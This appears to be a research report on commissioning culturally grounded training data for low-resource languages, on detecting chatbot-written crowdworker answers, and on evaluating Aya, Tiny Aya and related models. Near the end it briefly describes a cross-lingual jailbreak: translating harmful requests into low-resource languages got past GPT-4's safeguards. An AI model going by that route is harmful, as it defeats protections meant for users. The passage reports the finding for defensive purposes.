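| Live or in-person sessions | Nearly all unannounced use | A phone under the table | People who live far away, work long hours or can't speak freely in company |
| Unscripted speech | Pasting and machine translation | Reading a chatbot's answer aloud | People afraid that someone will recognise their voice; deaf signers, unless video is allowed |
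| Local coordinators | Strangers, duplicates and non-speakers | Friends whom the coordinator trusts | People outside the coordinator's circle |
| Peer review | Unnatural language and foreign assumptions | Fluent AI text; delegated ratings | Writers whose dialect or spelling reviewers dislike |
| Pay not tied to volume | The reward for rushing | People who use AI from lack of confidence | People who can't commit to fixed hours |

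Instructions not to use AI are easy to add, but they need to be direct. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues split 720 Prolific workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing AI use. Without any measures, an estimated 27.6% used AI. A polite request to write "in your own words" had no visible effect (28.5%), while the figure was 24.0% with a direct request not to use AI. It was 24.1% when copy and paste was disabled, and 15.8% when that was combined with the direct request. With about 80 people in each group, the small differences are uncertain, but the combined measures clearly helped, though about one worker in six still used AI.

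The direct request had a side effect: among summaries that the classifier judged human, those from workers who had received it kept fewer of the key terms. Xu and Malkin likewise found that measures against AI use did not necessarily improve the data. Slightly rougher answers are acceptable when the aim is to record opinions, but they matter if the same text will be used to train a model to write well.

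The instructions should also name what is allowed. "Use a dictionary, ask your aunt, don't ask a chatbot what to say" is easier to follow than a ban on "AI", which might seem to cover a phone's spellchecker. If contributors labelled text they had polished with AI, the project could sort it later, although people underreport. In the 2023 test, only 11 of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of using a model admitted it.

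Disabling paste discourages AI use but also removes evidence of it. In the first of the two Prolific studies from 2023, the classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text, compared with 9% of the others. Pasting is a useful clue but not proof. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, and it would be rash to assume they were all cheating. A project that records pasting without blocking it keeps this evidence and still lets a contributor paste in an answer she wrote during a power cut.

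Typing records were the best single test that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found. They flag text that arrives too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. None of the 211 people tested in person failed, compared with 37% of the MTurk sample. With a sample of 211, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, and it could be much higher among people typing Tifinagh letters on a cheap phone. Before relying on typing records, a project should watch about 100 of its own speakers type and count how many the test flags.

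Typing records can't protect ratings, because raters barely type. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also tested how respondents moved sliders, the input method PRISM used for ratings, but that test was not among the five useful ones. Hidden instructions that only software can read caught agents, but they would not catch a person who reads the answers aloud to a chatbot on another phone. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that none of them detected. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1, so cost currently protects projects from such agents, but it may fall.

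Peer review can make contamination worse if reviewers judge only quality. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people correctly recognised AI-generated texts only 40.45% of the time. Suppose 30% of submitted answers are AI-assisted, and reviewers accept 95% of those, because they are tidy, but only 80% of genuine ones. About 34% of the accepted answers will then be AI-assisted. It would be better to ask reviewers whether somebody from their town could have said this, because they are more likely to say no to an answer that is fluent but doesn't sound local.

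Knowing the contributors personally helps keep out both AI-generated text and human impostors. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an openly shared survey that expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a researcher named Litman traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little or no English, and found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker identities for sale. A coordinator who talks to each newcomer for five minutes in the community's language, such as Fongbe, would stop both. But one coordinator may recruit mainly relatives and allies, so it is safer to have two who work separately.

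Live sessions are practical even for volunteers. Awal's launch weekend took place both in Barcelona and online, and Aya's language ambassadors ran regular meetings where people wrote together. Few people would openly paste from a chatbot in front of friends. But a woman may not write honestly about divorce with her cousins in the room, so a private phone conversation with an interviewer from elsewhere would be better for sensitive subjects.

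Spoken contributions offer real protection against AI-written material only when they are unscripted, because a contributor could read AI-written text aloud. An interview with follow-up questions such as "why?" or "did that happen in your family?" is much harder to fake.

Changing how projects pay could plausibly reduce AI use, but this is untested. Sehgal and colleagues found no link between AI use and how many submissions a worker made in a day, which weakens the idea that high volume drives it. However, Prolific pays for each completed study, so the data can't show what effect hourly pay would have. AI use was higher in longer studies, so splitting long sessions into shorter ones may also help.

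A commissioner with a small budget for keeping out AI-written material should spend it on opinion data. A few hundred supervised conversations with known speakers are more useful as data on values than several thousand written answers of uncertain origin. Peer review and a check on heavy contributors may be enough for ordinary language data, where an AI-written sentence mostly risks adding bad grammar. Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers over many submissions instead of on one suspicious answer, which is also fairer to the workers.

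### Contributors whose views AI has already shaped

Even a contributor who follows every rule and writes alone by hand may repeat ideas she learned from a chatbot, and none of these safeguards would detect that.

There is good reason to expect AI suggestions to influence what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote it.

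This shows how AI suggestions affect writing while they are on the screen, so it is direct evidence against letting contributors polish their answers with AI. It is weaker evidence about unaided writing, because people may return to their own style when the suggestions stop. A shift in how somebody describes a festival also does not mean that she values it differently.

One reply to the objection is that a project should collect people's present views, however they came by them. Schools, missionaries, radio and television shaped opinions long before chatbots did, and nobody proposes to discard the views of everyone who went to a French-language school in Senegal. If a Zulu speaker changed her mind about marriage after talking to a chatbot, a project that rejected her answer in favour of what she believed at 15 would be overruling her. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues made a related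 point about text in 2023, saying they expected the line between human and synthetic writing to blur as AI tools became part of everyday work.

This reply is convincing about respect for the contributor but less convincing about the value of their answers as evidence. Commissioned data is partly meant to give models information they don't already have, and a hundred people who took their opinion from the same chatbot supply much less of it than a hundred who argued the question out with their families. Training on the first group's answers as if they were independent also completes the loop in the lock-in model. A chatbot differs from a village school in this respect because developers train chatbots on answers from people the chatbots have influenced.

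A project can therefore reasonably accept these views as the contributors' own and record how much contact each contributor has had with AI. It can ask people how often they use chatbots and whether they discuss personal decisions with them, then compare heavy and light users of similar age and schooling. A difference would not prove that chatbots had changed people's views, since people who seek out chatbots may have thought differently to begin with. Asking the same people again after a year or two would give better evidence.

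Excluding everyone who has used AI would be a mistake. It would have left PRISM with about 240 people, who would hardly have been typical of anyone else. But chatbots have probably had the least influence on speakers who are offline, whom online projects miss anyway. Interviewing them by phone or at home would make a sample more representative and, if done before they start using chatbots, provide a baseline for measuring AI's influence.

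## Training on the data and testing whether the model changes

Training on data that is human-written, well balanced and free of chatbot text may still barely change a model's answers. To find out whether the data makes a difference, a developer has to train the model with and without it and compare the results.

### A fair comparison

The two training runs should differ only in the commissioned data. A third run, with the commissioned pairs replaced by the same number of machine-translated ones, is also worth its cost. Almost any extra text improves a model in a language it handles badly, so without the third run nobody can tell whether speakers' own writing helped more than translations that cost a tiny fraction as much.

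The test questions should come from people who wrote none of the training data. Otherwise, the model can score well by imitating one contributor's phrasing. Aya can't meet this condition in Zulu or Sindhi, which had one writer each.

Native speakers then compare the answers without knowing which run produced them. It helps to ask them separately which answer is better written and which one somebody from their town might have given, because the new data may improve only one of these qualities. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a 53–47 result could easily be chance. A developer learns more from 100 judges making four comparisons each than from four judges making 100 each.

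Knowledge and values need separate tests, because a model may know that most fathers expect obedience and still never recommend it. A knowledge test uses questions with right answers, such as what people eat at a naming ceremony. A values test compares how often the model expresses a view with the share of people who hold it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 64% of a language's speakers think a young man should respect his father's wishes about marriage. If the model gives that advice in 10% of its answers before training and 35% afterwards, the gap has shrunk from 54 points to 29. A developer can average the gap over 100 such questions and compare the averages between runs.

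Some developers will prefer that a model set out both views rather than copy the percentages. That is also a reasonable aim, but they should choose it before seeing the results.

The same comparison should cover things the data was not meant to change, such as English, maths, other languages and refusing dangerous requests. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine all of a model's behaviour, so improving one ability can weaken another.

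### Tracing Aya's data in the first Aya model

Cohere's laboratory trained a model alongside the Aya Dataset, but the published trials could not isolate any effect of the dataset on the model. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024, *Aya Model*) started from mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on 203 million prompt-answer pairs. Volunteers supplied 199,500 of these, about one in a thousand.

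A training run used 25 million pairs, so the volunteer pairs would have made up less than 1% of the total if each were used once. The team repeated them to raise that share, and tried three mixtures.

| Mixture | Volunteers' pairs | Templates and existing datasets | Translated data | Times each volunteer pair appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards human writing | 25% | 30% | 45% | About 31 |
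| Weighted towards translation | 10% | 20% | 70% | About 13 |
| Weighted towards templates | 20% | 50% | 30% | About 25 |

All three mixtures contained the volunteers' pairs, and the shares of the other sources changed at the same time. Comparing the mixtures can therefore help a developer choose one, but it can't show what the model would have been like without the volunteers' pairs.

The best-known result has the same problem. Professional annotators in seven languages preferred Aya's answers about 75% of the time to those of mT0x, a model that the Aya team had trained from the same starting point on older instruction data. The preference reflects the whole training mixture, most of which came from templates and translation. The test also used the Dolly prompts that reviewers had chosen because they were not tied to one culture, so knowing about the Igbo new yam festival, for example, would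 not have helped a model.

None of the seven languages was from sub-Saharan Africa. The team also used GPT-4 as an automatic judge, but automatic judging is least reliable in the languages where human judges are hardest to find. The team left out Yoruba and Portuguese because no published figures showed how well GPT-4 handled them.

### Why Wolof was left out

The Aya Dataset includes Wolof, but the Aya model was not trained on the Wolof pairs. Üstün and colleagues chose mT5 as the base model because it covered 101 languages, more than any other open generative model, but Wolof was not among them. Teaching a model to follow instructions in a language absent from its pretraining data is difficult, so they dropped every pair in a language outside the 101. This removed only Wolof from the dataset's 65 languages.

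More than 80% of people in Senegal speak Wolof as a first or second language, according to Mbaye and colleagues, but the outcome depended on whether Google had included Wolof in a model several years earlier. A commissioner can avoid this problem by asking, before any writing begins, which base model the developer will use and whether it was trained on text in the language. If it wasn't, the commissioner should buy pretraining text first.

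The laboratory added Wolof to the Aya family in 2026, when it pretrained a new model of its own. Volunteers had written in Wolof three years earlier, in 2023. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), published in October, describes models that another project adapted to the language.

### From volunteers to model-written data

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) explains that, after the first Aya model, the laboratory found that adding languages in bulk hurt performance, so it narrowed its next models, Aya 23, to 23 languages covered in more depth. None of the 23 was from sub-Saharan Africa, although speakers of African languages had written more than a quarter of the Aya Dataset.

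The laboratory also began to rely on text written by other models. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) is based on the observation that no single model is the best teacher in every language. Its teachers included Aya 23, Llama 3, Gemma 2, and models that were particularly good at Chinese or Turkish. For each prompt, the method picks the answer of whichever teacher seems strongest, and a smaller model trains on those answers. Judges preferred the resulting models far more often than ones that had learned from the best single teacher. Win rates improved by up to 56.5%, with the largest gains in the languages with the fewest resources. Cohere used the method for Aya Expanse, released later in 2024, which also covered 23 languages.

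The process became more elaborate with Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that covers 70 languages, including ten African ones. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe how they extended existing instruction data to languages that lacked it:

1. A translation model turned the prompts into the target language, and the answers too if they were good enough.
2. For some conversational data, a large language model then rewrote the translated prompts to sound more natural, to be harder, or to include local references.
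3. For some of the data, three teacher models from Google, Cohere and DeepSeek each wrote an answer in the target language.
4. Cohere's Command A combined the best parts of the three answers into one.

This is a sensible way to get fluent answers cheaply. The makers report that Tiny Aya translated better than Gemma 3 4B, a Google model of similar size, in 46 of 55 languages. But the answers, like other model-written text, are a poor source of data about values. The "local references" reflect how a model depicts the place, and merging three teachers' answers can't add a view that is missing from all of them.

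It is also uncertain how evenly the method serves different languages. Salamanca and colleagues say the model's main aim is balanced performance, and they report smaller gaps between languages than in comparable models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested Tiny Aya beside models from Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources and did poorly in the others. The tests were different, so both findings may be correct, but a commissioner should want to see the scores for the language they are commissioning data in.

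Researchers still use the volunteers' work, partly to test models. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) compares models trained on plain translations with models trained on localised data in 36 European languages, and scores their answers to Aya's test prompts. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. It is a reasonable rough check on language, but it would penalise a good answer that reached the same opinion in other words.

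### How much culture each training stage contains

Cohere Labs has also examined how much cultural material training data contains. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used the language model Command A to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The model marked an item as cultural if it involved cultural facts, social norms, preferences or biases, or just mentioned things like food and holidays.

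| Dataset | Use | Share labelled cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction training | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | People's real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |
| Aya Dataset (newly written pairs) | Instruction training | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training | 50.3% |

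Sahu and colleagues' figures show a higher share in the preference data than in the instruction data, which doesn't quite fit the consistent decline they describe from pretraining to the later stages.

Maths explains most of the exception. Maths questions rarely mention anything cultural, and they make up 42% of the instruction prompts but only 4% of the preference prompts. In seven of the team's 11 subject areas, the preference data has a lower share of cultural prompts than the instruction data. If the preference data had the same mix of subjects as the instruction data, about 10% of it would count as cultural, a small decline from 12% in the instruction data.

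The much larger drop after pretraining is real but probably exaggerated. If the pretraining text had the instruction data's mix of subjects, about 35% of it would count as cultural instead of 65%. Command A was given whole documents from the pretraining text but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long article is much more likely to mention something like a saint's day than a one-line question is. The sample also wasn't typical of pretraining data, because English made up only about an eighth of it (100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language).

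People often disagreed about the labels. The team had three annotators check a subset in each of several languages and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. On the cultural label, the annotators' agreement ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command A's agreement with the majority of them ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. There were seven possible labels, so some of the disagreement was presumably over the kind of culture an item showed, which would not affect the shares in the table. Labeling errors might explain the gap between 12% and 18%, but the gap between Aya and OpenThoughts is wide enough to remain even if there were many errors.

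For Aya, asking speakers to invent prompts produced far more cultural material than ordinary instruction data contains, which is encouraging for anyone who commissions writing. But most of the cultural items in all the datasets were facts or passing references, and only some were value data.

Adding languages to a dataset brought in more countries, but it did not raise the share of cultural items or spread coverage evenly among countries that share a language. In the Portuguese part of CulturaX, 74% of the cultural items with an identifiable location were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal. The United States, Spain and France came next, ahead of Angola and Mozambique.

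### Training on the cultural items

Sahu and colleagues then tried two ways of using the labels in training. They translated 50,000 English prompts from the instruction data into Tiny Aya's other 66 languages, which gave 3.1 million examples.

In one experiment, they kept only the 15% of examples that Command A had labelled cultural and further trained the finished chat model, Tiny Aya Global, on them. In the other, they kept all the examples and wrote the labels into them. A prompt about a wedding in Lagos might carry tags for social norms, Nigeria, English and conversation, and the answer would begin with the same tags. They removed all the tags from half of the prompts and some from the rest, so that the model would learn to work without them. Then they trained one copy of the unfinished base model on the tagged examples and another on the same examples without tags.

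| Test | Chat model's score | Change after training on cultural items | Base model's score after untagged training | Change when examples had tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms in different countries) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
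| MGSM (school maths) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |

Training on the cultural items alone was close to useless. It added 0.2 points on norms and cost five in maths.

Tagging worked much better, raising the score on norms from 65.4 to 73.4, higher than the chat model's. But the tagged model still scored below the chat model on the other four tests. The chat model had trained on a larger and better mixture. Scores on knowledge of everyday culture fell slightly in both experiments, which is a good reason to report norms and knowledge separately, since an average of the two would have hidden the drop.

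The tags also recorded each example's subject, task, place and language, so it isn't clear how much of the eight points came from the cultural tag. Tagging takes little effort, so it is still worth trying. A commissioner who records where each contributor lives and which dialect they speak can give the developer more reliable tags than a model's guesses.

Both experiments used machine translations of English prompts rather than commissioned data, so a "cultural" item in Wolof could easily be a question about Thanksgiving. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies got better results by fine-tuning on material that people had selected for its cultural content, and suggest that creating such data may work better than extracting it from a general dataset. This is plausible, and the three-run comparison described above would test it.

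### Training on ratings

There is less evidence that ratings from varied people change a model's values. PRISM's welfare experiments involved choosing among existing models, not training a new one. In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and a simulated rater that always favoured one value. The models barely learned that value unless the answers being rated had been written to differ.

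The team tried putting preferences into the prompt, training on the preferred answers, training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. All four methods struggled to learn varied preferences from answers that were too alike, so a developer can't make up for a lack of variety in an existing dataset by choosing a better algorithm.

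The simulated rater also made the task easier than it would be with people, who are inconsistent, care about several things at once and get tired. Real ratings are likely to have a smaller effect, even with well-chosen answers.

Community Alignment could support a more direct test. A developer would train one reward model on the choices of most of the Indian annotators and another on those of most of the Italian annotators, then use both to predict the choices of the remaining annotators. If the Indian model predicted Indian choices no better than the Italian model did, the ratings would have added nothing specific to India. The test would take little compute because it doesn't require training a chatbot.

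Studies with narrower aims have found stronger results. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The researchers found it hard to collect pairs of better and worse answers, so they combined ordinary instruction training with a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Toxic output fell by 99%. The same review covers SEALGuard, which checks requests in Southeast Asian languages for harm. Its developers trained it on 266,000 harmful prompts, some local and some translated, and it was 48% better at stopping attacks than LlamaGuard, Meta's more English-centred equivalent.

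These gains are large partly because most people in Singapore agree on what counts as abuse, so the training data is consistent. Data on whether a son should obey his father contains conflicting views, so training on it is unlikely to produce a change as large as 99%.

### Fluency and values

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model that writes a language well has also absorbed its speakers' attitudes from text in that language, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. If it has, a commissioner might not need to collect data on values separately.

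Each prompt told the model to imagine surveying people on a topic and to write down their replies, because models asked for their own opinions tend to agree with whatever they are asked about. GPT-3.5 then sorted the replies into those for and those against. The team ranked the topics by the share of replies in favour, and ranked them again by the share in favour in the World Values Survey or its European counterpart. A model's score was the correlation between the two rankings, so it would get 1 if it put the topics in the same order of popularity as people in the country did.

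The team tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the population's values more closely in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the models with better language skills matched Dutch opinion less closely.

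The highest scores were about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study had correlations of 0.7 to 0.95 with each other on a slightly different measure. These countries therefore resembled one another much more than any model resembled them. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. The corresponding number was three in Danish and zero in Portuguese.

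Consistency predicted a model's score better than language ability did. The models often gave different answers when the team asked about the same topic again, and those whose answers changed less matched people better. If training on commissioned data makes a model's answers more consistent, its score may rise even if its values haven't changed, so testers should ask each question many times and report consistency separately.

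Each family had only three models, so one unusual model could skew the result for a language. All six models are now old, and the four languages are European ones with plenty of text. However, the uniform values that Zhang and colleagues found in 21 later models are consistent with these findings. The ranking measure is also lenient, since a model that overstated support for every topic by 20 points would get a perfect score, while the average gap described earlier would be 20.

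For low-resource languages, a model's language ability could at first be more closely tied to how well its answers match those of local people. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help up to some threshold, since a model has to understand a question before it can answer as a local would, and that other things matter more beyond it. If so, an early Chichewa text collection might improve both the model's Chichewa and its match with local answers, while a later one might improve only its Chichewa.

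### Checking for losses

Training on a new language can weaken a model elsewhere. *BYOL*, the project that trained models in Chichewa and Māori, dealt with this by merging models after training. Its formula is

M = G₀ + α(G₁ − G₀) + β(E − G₀).

G₀ is the weights of the original pretrained model, G₁ those of its ordinary chat version, and E those of the version trained on Chichewa. The first bracket is the change that turned the original into a chatbot, and the second is the change from training on Chichewa. The developer uses α and β to set how much of each change to add. With α at 1 and β at 0, the result is the ordinary chatbot, and raising β adds more of the change from Chichewa training. The merged models kept their abilities in English and other languages, and the versions with 4 billion parameters scored higher on Chichewa and Māori tests than a Gemma model about seven times as large.

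Merging with a β below 1 weakens everything the model learned from the Chichewa data, including manners and opinions. Skill tests would miss the loss of manners and opinions, which may not fade at the same rate as vocabulary. The developer should therefore run the values test on both the merged model that people will use and the version trained on Chichewa.

Safety also needs to be checked in both the new language and the model's original ones. Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless, so a model trained to improve its Wolof might also become more willing to answer harmful requests in Wolof. Refusals were often weaker in low-resource languages even before fine-tuning. In a 2023 experiment, translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared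 with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

### What developers report doing

Cohere has been the most open about training on commissioned data, and its Aya 23 models drew on the wider Aya Collection. *BYOL* and the Polish PLLuM project also report training on commissioned data. PLLuM's e-mail conventions are among the few specific model behaviors that a developer credits to a small amount of commissioned writing.

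Meta's researchers published Community Alignment, and any developer can download PRISM, but neither fact is evidence that a company has trained its products on the data.

Public input can also reach a model through its written rules. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they disagreed.

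Changing a model's specification has advantages over using ratings. A sentence in a specification applies to every conversation, anyone can read it, and outsiders can see exactly which words changed. Specifications also give minorities a way to influence the model that pooled ratings don't, because a rule can require the model to ask about someone's faith before advising them on marriage even if only 10% of people would want that.

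But 1,000 people is a small sample for a worldwide exercise. Split evenly among 20 countries, it would include only 50 people from each, with a margin of error of about 14 points per country. OpenAI also decided which disagreements to act on. A new sentence in a document doesn't affect users until the model is trained or instructed to follow it. OpenAI or any other developer could show that this had happened by publishing the model's answers to the disputed prompts before and after the change, and letting the people who had objected say whether the new answers were better.
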